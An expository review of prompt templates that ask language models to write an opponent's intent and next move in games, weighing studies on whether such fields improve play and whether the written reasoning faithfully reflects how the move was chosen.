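# Prompt templates that make language models state an opponent's intent and next move: effects on play and value as evidence

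## What the templates ask a model to write

A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can play a game when a prompt describes the rules and the position in words and the model answers with a move. Researchers have had these models play chess, poker, bargaining games and many others. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these games by what makes each kind hard, which for strategy games is planning against an opponent who adapts. Prompts handle this opponent in different ways. The baseline prompt in *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of repeated two-player games, tells the model to return one number and forbids any explanation. Many prompts let the model reason in free text before it answers. Others use a template, a fixed series of labelled fields that the model must fill in: what the opponent intends, what the opponent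 expects, what the model itself intends, and how the opponent will reply.

Such fields raise the questions of whether a model that fills them in plays better and whether the text reflects the computation that picked the move. People often assume that a model's written reasoning does reflect its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports using a language model to sort 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning text, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

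### The fields of Strat-Reasoner

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the most explicit templates, as part of a method for training a small language model on two-player games with alternating turns. The model must first summarize the position in one sentence and then complete three sentences with gaps. The first is "Because ... I believe the opponent's intent is ...", with a gap for the reason and a bracket labeled OpponentIntent at the end. The second has the same structure and ends in a bracket labeled OpponentPrediction. The third has three brackets, labeled MyIntent, MyAction and MyPrediction. The fields are as follows, where t is the current turn.

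| Field, in the order of the prompt | Turn | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| OpponentIntent | t − 1 | What the opponent was trying to do with its last move |
| OpponentPrediction | t | The move that the opponent expects the model to make now |
| MyIntent | t | What the model is trying to do |
| MyAction | t | The move it has chosen |
| MyPrediction | t + 1 | The opponent's next move |

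OpponentPrediction is a second-order belief, a belief about somebody else's belief. OpponentIntent and MyPrediction are first-order beliefs about what the opponent wants or will do. This distinction appeared in templates before Strat-Reasoner. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024), on a Chinese card game for teams, has a planning step in which the model infers the other players' cards from their past play. In a second-order version of that step, the model also considers what an adversary believes about its own intentions.

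He et al. name four key fields when they describe their method. MyAction appears only in the prompt, but it matters a good deal because it makes the model write down its chosen move before it predicts the opponent's reply.

Before filling in any field, the model reasons in free form, a step that He and colleagues added because they feared a rigid format and a fixed order would make it reason worse. The model then writes everything in the table inside its reasoning section and gives the official move afterwards, in a separate answer section. The prompt also forbids going back over earlier sentences and states that a response in the wrong format immediately loses the game. A model that obeys will therefore fill in every bracket, even when the position gives it no basis for doing so.

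Some of these fields are easier to check than others. MyPrediction can be checked against the opponent's next move. OpponentIntent and OpponentPrediction describe what the opponent intends and predicts, which the moves don't show directly. When the opponent is a model filling in the same template, its own MyIntent and MyPrediction can serve as a substitute, and the training method relies on that comparison. A search program that chooses moves by counting simulated wins writes no statement of intent, so it provides nothing to compare these fields with.

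### One token after another

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes how each token becomes part of the context for everything the model computes after it. Text can therefore influence only what comes later. Diffusion language models are an exception because they need not write from left to right, and *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests them with prompts that require the answer before the reasoning. The templates discussed here are used with ordinary left-to-right models.

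Later text can depend on earlier text, but it doesn't have to. When the model writes its move, the prompt is still in the context with the whole position in it, and the move can come straight from there. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two paths that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress an intermediate possibility: extra tokens always shift the odds of the tokens that follow, and they may do so helpfully without leading to the answer by any logic a reader could follow.

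A model can also settle on part of its output before writing it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic traced the computations of its model Claude and found that, when Claude writes verse, it considers rhyming words first and then writes the line to end with one. Something similar can happen with actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a model's internal activations, to tell whether a model would call an outside tool such as a search engine. The probe scored above 90 per cent for two models on two benchmarks, before the model had written any reasoning. One of the models was Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues train.

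Tool calls differ from game moves, and the pattern does not always hold. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model reasons in writing before deciding whether to intervene. A probe predicted the decision little better than the text alone until near the end of the reasoning, when its score rose sharply to 0.976 out of 1. The paper interprets this as the decision forming while the model writes, but the probe may only be detecting a word that is about to appear. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a case in which a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, and scored 0.857 one token before. Neither result supports a general rule about when a model decides.

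The order of the fields can still limit a model's reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a format puts the conclusion first, the model commits to an answer before it has produced the reasoning that might have informed it. A required field can also prevent this. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes two models that did better on logic puzzles, by 4 to 13 per cent, when they had to answer in a structured format. Without one, they tended to open with a table and fill it in before they had worked through the clues. A dedicated reasoning field made them work through the clues first. These were a minority of the cases in that study, but they show why a designer might care where a field goes.

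In Strat-Reasoner's template, OpponentIntent and OpponentPrediction come before MyAction and so could inform it, but MyPrediction comes after it and could not. MyPrediction could still change the official answer, which comes last, but only if the model departed from the move it had just written, and the ban on revisiting earlier sentences discourages that. The model also reasons in free form before it fills in any field. If it weighs the opponent's reply and picks a move during that reasoning, all five fields describe a choice it has already made.

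The same words in a template field could be an input to the model's choice, a summary of that choice, or text with no bearing on it.

*EpiAgent* (2026) has a design that makes more of the forward direction. It splits each decision in two. The model first writes a guess ẑ about the opponent's private information, such as a hidden card, and then chooses an action a given that guess. With h for the history of play and z for the model's own private information, the policy is

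π(a | h, z) = E[ μ(a | h, z, ẑ) ],

where the average runs over guesses ẑ drawn from the belief step and μ is the planning step. What the opponent does next then serves to score the guess. The paper remarks that this sequence suits a model that writes token by token. Even so, μ receives h and z as well as ẑ, and a planning step that ignored the guess would satisfy the formula just as well.

### Best responses and levels of thinking

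Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what the opponent fields are meant to do. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the opponent will do. Someone who expects Rock should play Paper. In symbols, if u(s, a) is the payoff from playing s against a, then

BR(a) = argmax over s of u(s, a).

This does not specify where the belief about a comes from. Level-k theory derives it by starting from a player who does not think about others at all. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the standard recursion. The level-0 action is fixed from outside, and each higher level plays the best response to the level below it, a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)).

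The usual illustration of level-k reasoning is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes level-0 players as choosing at random and averaging 50. A level-1 player expects 50 and chooses 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. The choices fall towards zero, the game's only equilibrium. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples of how team members express this reasoning to each other. A level-1 member supposes that everybody will choose 50 or 55 and proposes about 35. A level-2 member supposes that everybody else will make the same calculation and choose 40, so the team should choose two thirds of 40.

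OpponentPrediction prompts directly for the second of these steps, familiarly known as "I think that you think". How much this step can help depends on the game. In Kuhn poker, one of the games He et al. train on, two players each hold one hidden card from a jack, a queen and a king, and bet once. A bluff works only if the other player takes the bet as a sign of a strong card, so it helps to know what the opponent believes. In a game with no hidden information, a player who can search far enough ahead does not need to model the opponent to avoid losing.

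A move also may not reveal the reasoning behind it. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players who each claim a share of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player's best response is to claim everything else, and a level-2 player's best response to that is to claim the original bundle. The level-0 and level-2 players make the same claim, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

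Theory of mind, a broader term from psychology, is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, intentions and goals. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour accordingly. They had several open models play Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that never changed its move. The models predicted the opponent's move correctly more than 90% of the time, but most played little better than at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to predicting rock and still playing scissors.

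The models were old, mostly from the Llama 2 family. More importantly, Riemer and colleagues asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts. A template puts both in the same text, so the stated belief is already in the model's context when it writes the move. Only experiments can show whether this closes the gap.

### A winning move and its five fields

He et al. give a full example from tic-tac-toe. The model plays X, and O has just taken the top right corner.

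| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | O | empty | O |
| Row 1 | X | X | empty |
| Row 2 | empty | empty | empty |

X wins at once by playing row 1, column 2, written (1,2). The model's free-form reasoning wanders for a while. It considers (0,1) and two of the squares in the bottom row, wonders more than once whether O might block, and then settles on (1,2) as the correct move. Only after that does it fill in the template:

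- OpponentIntent: to complete a row or diagonal.
- OpponentPrediction: X at (1,2), to finish the middle row.
- MyIntent: finish the middle row.
- MyAction: X at (1,2).
- MyPrediction: O blocks by playing at (1,2).

The move (1,2) wins the game whatever the opponent intends, so it gives no support to the first two fields. Both fit the board poorly. O can complete the top row but not a diagonal, because X holds the centre. X already had two in the middle row before O's last turn, so an opponent who expected X to finish that row and wanted to stay in the game would have blocked it. O played in the corner instead. O may have been careless, but the position is still evidence against OpponentPrediction.

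MyPrediction is worse because it gives an impossible move. X is already on (1,2), and the game is over. The template required a reply from the opponent, and the model wrote one. The predicted move may be left over from the free-form reasoning, which mentioned the risk of a block several times.

None of this harmed the play. The game would be scored as a win, and MyIntent and MyAction on their own show a sensible plan and a move that carries it out. Testing whether opponent fields affect play requires positions in which the best move depends on the opponent.

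### Accuracy, consistency, faithfulness

The example combines three properties that readers need to distinguish when assessing the later evidence. Accuracy is how well a field matches the fact it describes. For example, MyPrediction is accurate if it names the move the opponent makes next. Consistency is how well the fields agree with the chosen move, which anyone can judge from the text alone. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the move. The kind of unfaithfulness that worries people most is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model writes a reason after the choice is effectively settled and the reason has no influence on it.

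A field can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors actually plays Rock, and we could rerun the model with a different forecast written in the field.

| The field has only | Forecast | Model's move | With a different forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rock | Scissors | Still Scissors |
| Consistency | Paper | Scissors | Still Scissors |
| Faithfulness | Paper | Rock | The move changes |

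In the first two rows, the model plays Scissors whatever it forecasts. Its forecast happens to be true in one row and to suit the move in the other. In the last row, the model does base its move on its forecast, but the forecast is wrong and the model mistakenly assumes that Rock beats Paper. Its written reasoning is still faithful, because it shows how the model chose the move. For this reason, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for judging reasoning text, tells its judges to assess faithfulness separately from the correctness of the steps.

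Real cases are harder to classify. In Zhang and Sarkar's game, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus 24 for being exactly two below the opponent or 8 for being exactly one below. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player names 68, and each further level names two less, down to 50 at level 10. Four models received thirty past moves of a level-9 opponent, whose typical number is 52, and identified that number almost exactly in their reasoning. The best response to 52 is 50, but the models played 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

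By the paper's measure, this is a case of accuracy without consistency, but the difference in payoff is small. If the opponent is certain to say 52, playing 50 earns 74 points and playing 70 earns 70. If the opponent says 52 only with probability p, playing 50 earns about 50 + 24p, which beats 70 only when p is above five sixths. The thirty past moves did contain random variation, so a model with moderate doubts about its forecast could have good reason to play 70. When a field records only a move, without a probability, a reader cannot tell such doubts from a failure to act on the forecast.

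Consistency is easy to check, but it is also easy to mistake for stronger evidence than it is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes plausibility, the appearance of coherence, from faithfulness. Because language models are very good at writing coherent text, an inconsistency is more informative than consistency. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside them. MyPrediction in the tic-tac-toe example is a similar warning, although a mismatch can also come from a mistake in faithfully reported reasoning, as in the last row of the table above.

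A correct answer does not show that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored unfaithfulness numerically and found no consistent association between the scores and whether the answer was correct.

For reasoning to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require, among other things, that a step be causally relevant. If replacing a statement with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the statement had no effect on it. They also require completeness, which means the text discloses the factors that mattered. Jia and colleagues express similar requirements in terms of information theory, with P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer. The reasoning is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains after reading it, so that H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt then adds almost no information about the answer,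 so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is necessary if the answer depends causally on it.

Strat-Reasoner's template meets the first of these demands almost automatically. The MyAction field contains the move, so anyone who reads the fields can name the answer, even if every opponent field holds nonsense. Necessity is harder to meet, and Jia and colleagues note that no transcript can establish it. Testing it requires changing the text and checking whether the move changes too.

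## Whether asking for a prediction first improves play

The simplest opponent field asks the model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, call this "social chain-of-thought", after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. The idea dates from their 2023 preprint, and the models they tested are from around the same time: GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B.

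Akata and colleagues had the models play games with two options per player, mostly for ten rounds. The baseline prompt gave the rules and the history of play, and the model answered with a single token.

### Taking turns in Battle of the Sexes

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

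| | Partner: football | Partner: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two events, starting with football, the event GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds and matched its partner's choice in five. Changing the labels, the order of the options, the currency or the cover story made no difference. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that the other event was worth more to GPT-4, it chose that event every time.

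When asked in a separate run to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 nevertheless got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the prompt described a game between two other players. Turning this prediction into a move is easy, because the best response is to match the partner's choice. But the baseline prompt left no room to write the prediction down. While computing one token, the model had to recognise the alternation, work out that 7 points beat none, and reject the option with a 10 next to it. It kept choosing the option with the larger number, which suggests that the last step was the obstacle, although the experiment did not test this directly.

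With social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. Its separate predictions had also been correct from round 5 onward.

| Ten rounds with the alternating program | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 5 | 50 |
| Prediction, then move | 8 | 71 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 10 | 85 |

This large gain is the best-known result in favour of opponent fields, but it did not hold in every game the same paper reports. When GPT-4 had the other role and preferred ballet, asking for a prediction first lowered its coordination with the alternating program from 50% to 30%, though it raised its coordination with a program that always chose football from 0% to 100%. Each figure seems to come from a single ten-round game, so neither the failure nor the successes deserve much weight alone.

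In a larger experiment with human partners, 195 people each played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, which either was or was not asked for a prediction first. In Battle of the Sexes, the request increased coordination and clearly raised the participants' average score (the Bayes factor was 80.6, meaning that the data were about 80 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none). Better coordination also raised the pair's combined score, because each matched round earns them 17 points in total. But the participants' higher scores don't show that GPT-4 gained too, since it could help its partner by giving way more often without gaining anything itself. Participants were also more likely to think the prompted GPT-4 was human.

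In the Prisoner's Dilemma, asking for a prediction first slightly increased joint cooperation and left scores about the same (Bayes factor 0.2). A forecast has little to offer there because, within one round, defecting is the best response to either move. It scores 10 instead of 8 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round.

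The effect of the current move on the opponent's later moves might justify cooperating, but a forecast of the opponent's simultaneous choice doesn't include that effect.

### Higher scores from poor forecasts

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried the same request with newer models and two other games. In the first, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee wants to shirk only when the employer does not inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked their choices and took account of what they would expect it to do. The table shows their average earnings per round in cents. Human players earned about 27 cents per round.

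| Model | Move only | Prediction, then move | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

All three models that were asked for a prediction first earned far more than they did without the request, but only one of them predicted the employer better than a coin flip. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better predictive reasoning. That may be right for GPT-4.1, but it cannot fully explain Gemini's improvement, because Gemini's predictions were wrong more often than right.

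Asking for a prediction may also help by making the models less predictable, which is an advantage in this game even if their forecasts are poor. Without the request, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and an employee who almost always shirks is easy to catch. With the request, the shares rose to about 40% and 47%, and both models switched between working and shirking much more often. Across the human and model groups, more switching went with higher earnings.

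The changes were at least partly systematic, however. Sohail and colleagues fitted several decision rules to the models' choices. When the prompt asked for a prediction, the best fit for every model was a rule that responds to the employer's past behaviour. For DeepSeek, this was "fictitious play", which estimates how often the opponent takes each action and plays the best response. For the other two, it was a rule that also accounts for how one's own moves shape the opponent's expectations. A model can respond to the employer's record in this way and still lose the guessing contest, because the employer is adapting too.

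The second game was Rock, Paper, Scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, played against programs of three levels of sophistication. Asking for a prediction first did not change DeepSeek's overall score, but the score fell by about 0.12 points with each level of opponent sophistication instead of 0.23. Since the average was unchanged, this implies that the request lowered DeepSeek's score against the simplest program and raised it against the most sophisticated one.

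DeepSeek's ordinary play best matched a rule that keeps revising its estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. When it was asked to predict the opponent's next move first, its play best matched fictitious play, which makes no such estimate. The request may have directed the model towards the opponent's recent choices and away from what kind of opponent it faced. Sohail and colleagues suspect that the request was too vague for this game and that smaller models need more specific instructions.

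### A forecast written after the move

In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf entered small open models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move (tit-for-tat). They used one prompt to ask only for a move and another, the "theory of mind" prompt, to ask also what the opponent would do. Players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the other player 0.

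| Model | Cooperation, without → with | Points, without → with | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% → 7.8% | 2,421 → 2,210 | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.2% → 48.5% | 2,555 → 2,058 | 81% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 90.3% → 0% | 2,081 → 2,228 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% → 54.3% | 862 → 889 | 79% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9% → 73.7% | 841 → 686 | 63% |
| Falcon 7B | 51.4% → 57.4% | 882 → 875 | 79% |

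Two of the six models gained points. Qwen 2.5 3B, which made the most accurate forecasts, lost nearly 500. The three smallest models also played each other, which makes their totals harder to compare. The program that always defects scored 392 points less in the second tournament, although it had not changed, because the models it played cooperated less. By comparison, Llama 3.2 3B's loss of 211 points is mild, and it rose from fourth place to third. The three larger models played only the programs, so their results are easier to compare.

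The prompt told the models to list their own action first and the predicted action second, without giving any reasoning. The written prediction therefore came after the move, as MyPrediction does in Strat-Reasoner, and could not have influenced it. Falcon 3 3B still went from cooperating nine times out of ten to never cooperating.

The cause was already in the prompt when the model began to write. It may have been the mention of an opponent who makes choices, or the change from a one-word answer to a list. Falcon wasn't simply copying the sample answer, which had "Cooperate" in both positions. Asking for a prediction can evidently change play a great deal even when the prediction itself has no effect. An experiment that compares only scores with and without the request couldn't show whether the request or the prediction made the difference.

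### When predicting the next move is not enough

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that play settles into an equilibrium of the single round if every player predicts the others' next actions, plays a best response to that prediction, and gradually learns to predict correctly. Such an equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player gains by deviating alone. The proof excludes games like Rock, Paper, Scissors, where no such set of moves exists.

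In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. A player who correctly predicts cooperation and plays the best response to it will defect. To sustain cooperation, a player must compare whole courses of play, including the punishment that a defection would bring.

Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B playing against a copy of itself in five games, each lasting at least 200 rounds. The baseline chose its move directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Social chain-of-thought used two prompts, one for the forecast and one for the move. Kang measured how often the pair's moves in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium. The baseline already scored 100% in four games. In the fifth, where a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy, the forecast raised the score from 0% to 100%.

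Players can match an equilibrium and still earn little. One equilibrium of the seller's game is poor quality and no sale, which gives both players nothing. Kang then described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the models to expect the opponent to follow it. Neither the baseline nor the forecast prompt led the players to follow the cooperative path in any of the five games. A procedure that played out future rounds under different strategies led them to follow it at least 99.5% of the time.

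When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy experience, predicting first sometimes made play worse. The share of late rounds played at an equilibrium fell from 100% to 70.9% in a game of price promotions, and from 69.1% to 60.0% in a game where one player decides whether to help another who may stop working. Predicting the opponent's move does not help a model that has misjudged the payoffs, because it uses those payoffs to choose its best response.

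Some prompts ask for more than a forecast to make up for this. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt in which one sentence tells the model to consider both what the opponent will probably do and which action serves the model's own long-run interest. This is sensible advice for a player, but it combines two instructions, so a researcher can't tell which one caused any gain.

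### Other reasons for a higher score

The results so far show several ways that asking for a prediction can change a model's score without improving its understanding of the opponent. Each needs a separate comparison.

| Possible source of a gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More text before the answer | Reasoning of similar length that never mentions the opponent |
| A hint that the opponent matters | The same hint, with the forecast written after the move or not at all |
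| A list of strategies the opponent might use | The same list in both prompts |
| A shift towards cooperation or defection | Several games, some of which punish that shift |
| Less repetitive play | A random forecast in place of the model's own |
| A weaker preference for one answer label | The same game with the labels swapped |

Most studies compare a prompt that asks for a prediction with one that asks only for a move. This changes the first two items on the list together, and often the output format as well. The studies by Akata and colleagues and by Sohail and colleagues both have this problem. Akata and colleagues also describe social chain-of-thought in two ways, as predicting the other player's action and as imagining the possible actions and their outcomes. Imagining the outcomes could improve a choice even if the model could not predict what its partner would do, because it makes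 the model go through the payoffs.

Riemer and colleagues also tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning, measuring the average loss per round compared with the best possible play. For Mistral Large 2 in Battle of the Sexes, against a partner using a tit-for-tat style of strategy, step-by-step reasoning cut the loss from 2.17 to 0.22. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it made no real difference (2.58 and 2.66), but another technique, in which the model first rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant material, cut the loss to 0.45. Neither technique involves asking the model for its partner's next move. Extra reasoning in general can therefore produce a gain like the one Akata and colleagues found in Battle of the Sexes, though their model and partner were different.

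Better predictions also did not guarantee much better play. In Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that never changed its move, having Mistral reflect on its earlier results raised its rate of correct predictions from 91.1% to 96.7%, but its loss per round fell only from 0.181 to 0.156.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of extra reasoning from that of a hint about the partner. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they pick the same word without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. If both know the other's profession, *stitches* is the natural choice. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose *scalpel*, the word a surgeon would pick. If neither knows, any word tied to a profession is risky,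 and the researchers expect both to choose *bicycle*.

The study compared three prompts in 14 models. The first asked for only the word, the second for step-by-step reasoning and then the word, and the third for step-by-step reasoning about what the other player would do, given what each knew about the other. The second and third prompts had the same output format, so a difference in their results comes mainly from the reference to the other player.

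The prompts did not rank in the same order across models. Both reasoning prompts tended to reduce accidental matches, in which two players agreed on a word the situation gave them no good reason to expect. They sometimes also increased the expected matches, mostly in the strongest models. Referring to the partner helped most when neither player knew the other's profession. In that case, most models almost always failed with the two general prompts but coordinated in about 10% to 30% of games with the prompt that mentioned the partner.

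This is evidence, though narrow, that a hint about the partner can add something to reasoning alone. The third prompt told the model to work from what the other player knew about it. In this condition the other player knew nothing about the model, which is why *bicycle* is the right choice. The prompt therefore pointed to the solution more than a plain request for a prediction would. Each combination of model, condition and prompt also had only ten games, so one lucky match changes a result by ten percentage points.

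In Kang's design, the baseline and the forecast prompt had the same names and descriptions of candidate strategies, so that list cannot explain the jump in the seller's game. The jump could still come from either the forecast or the extra step of computation that came with it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes are useful together for studying shifts in cooperation, because a model that simply became more obliging would do well in Battle of the Sexes but could be exploited in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a prediction first, the model and its human partners jointly cooperated slightly more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and coordinated more often in Battle of the Sexes. These results fit a more obliging GPT-4 about as well as a more perceptive one. Gunal and colleagues found that a similar request made some models less cooperative and others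 more so. A general shift towards cooperation therefore can't explain all the effects, but the direction of the shift may determine which models benefit in a given tournament.

Language models often prefer one answer letter to another regardless of what it stands for. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined this in 1,000 repeated games with actions called A and B. When the prompt explicitly stated a belief about the opponent's strategy, the model chose more evenly between the letters and was more likely to find the best response when that response was B. The stated belief helped the model choose a better move in this case, but part of the benefit came from correcting its letter preference, and a prompt that corrected this preference by other means might work as well.

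None of these studies replaced the model's forecast with a random one while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would be most informative for the inspection game, where even Gemini's poor forecasts came with a large gain. If random forecasts had done equally well, the forecast's content would not have mattered. Economists have a related concern about human players, whose choices can change just because someone asks what they believe.

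### Models that already reason

Much of this evidence comes from comparing prompts that request a prediction with prompts that elicit no reasoning. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the relevant comparison for them is between reasoning with and without the request, which few studies make.

Sohail and colleagues left GPT-5 out of the prompted condition because it reasons by default. GPT-5 earned 26.6 cents per round in the inspection game, close to the 27.8 GPT-4.1 earned when asked for a prediction. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it beat the human average against every type of opponent and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. In both games, the rules that best fitted its choices involve reasoning about the opponent. Such a model may well consider the opponent's next move unprompted, in which case a forecast field would add little, but the experiment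 did not test this. Kang's model can also reason, but Kang switched reasoning off for the baseline.

Gemini 3.1 Pro in the word game is the main exception. It matched its copy almost perfectly with all three prompts when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt mentioned what the players knew about each other. So a capable reasoning model can still overlook something about its partner that a single sentence would make it notice. This supports asking a well-chosen question about the opponent, but it is little evidence on whether the answer belongs in a labelled field.

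### The cost of a fixed format

Requiring labelled fields could make a model reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues raised this concern in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which compared free answers with answers in formats such as JSON, a notation of named fields that software can read. The models did worse on reasoning tasks when the format was strict, but better on some classification tasks. Part of the decline occurred because, in one test, a model put the answer field before the reasoning field.

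Later that year .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, replied that the structured answers had received worse prompts. It reran several of the tests with better prompts and found the structured answers slightly ahead. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but its objection is fair, because a comparison of formats has to keep the instructions, the examples and the room for reasoning the same to measure the effect of format. The logic puzzles in *The Format Tax*, where a required reasoning field improved the answers of two models, support the same point.

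Direct evidence from games is sparse. In a hide-and-seek game, *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that having models state the opponent's strategy and next action helped GPT-5.4 as the hider but hurt Qwen2.5 against one type of opponent.

The baseline's format matters just as much. Akata and colleagues allowed GPT-4 only one token for its move. Social chain-of-thought gave the model a forecast to work from and also relaxed that limit. In the study by Gunal and colleagues, both prompts forbade reasoning, so asking for a prediction only made the required answer longer. Four of the six models lost points. Sohail and colleagues enforced structured output in all their conditions, which removed the difference between free and structured text, but the conditions still differed in what the model could write before its move.

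For a template as long as Strat-Reasoner's, the fair baseline would be the same free-form reasoning followed directly by the move. Any gain over that baseline would have to come from the template's fields or the instructions that describe them. If the baseline allowed only a move, the gain would also include the benefit of the free-form reasoning that comes before the fields.

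## Systems that pass the prediction to a separate decision step

With a template, the model gives its forecast and its move in one answer. Some systems separate the two steps. One call to the model produces the forecast, a program copies it into a new prompt, and a second call, or ordinary code, picks the move. Kang's version of social chain-of-thought already worked this way, with one prompt for each step. Other systems build a description of the opponent over many rounds and derive the forecast from it.

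Making the prediction and the decision in separate calls ensures that the forecast is an input to the decision, whereas a template leaves this open. The second call receives only the text that the program passes to it, including the forecast. If the model leaned towards a move while writing the forecast, that leaning ends with the first call.

The second call can still bypass the forecast in the way Jia and colleagues describe, because it usually sees the rules, the position and the history as well. Both calls also tend to go to the same model, which may favour the same move twice for reasons that neither text mentions. Judging faithfulness therefore requires knowing whether the second step would have picked a different move if the program had given it a different forecast. Reading the code is enough to establish this when the second step is code that computes a best response, but if it is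 a model, someone has to change the forecast and see whether the move changes.

### Guesses that earn their place

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system of this kind, built on GPT-4, in *Hypothetical Minds*. They tested it on Melting Pot, a collection of games in which players move around a grid. In one of these games, Running With Scissors, two players collect coloured items that stand for rock, paper and scissors. One player then starts a duel, and the mix of items each is carrying decides the score. Neither player can see what the other has collected.

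After each duel, the system works as follows.

1. The model estimates what the opponent was carrying from its own items and its score.
2. The program compares this estimate with what each earlier guess about the opponent's strategy had predicted, and updates a value for each guess.
3. Unless one guess has already proved itself, the model writes a new one, for example that the opponent always plays scissors. It sees the best earlier guesses and can refine them.
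4. The model uses the leading guess to predict what the opponent will collect next, and decides what to collect in order to beat it.
5. A further call breaks this plan into small steps, and pathfinding code carries them out.

The value V of a guess starts at zero and changes by the rule

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

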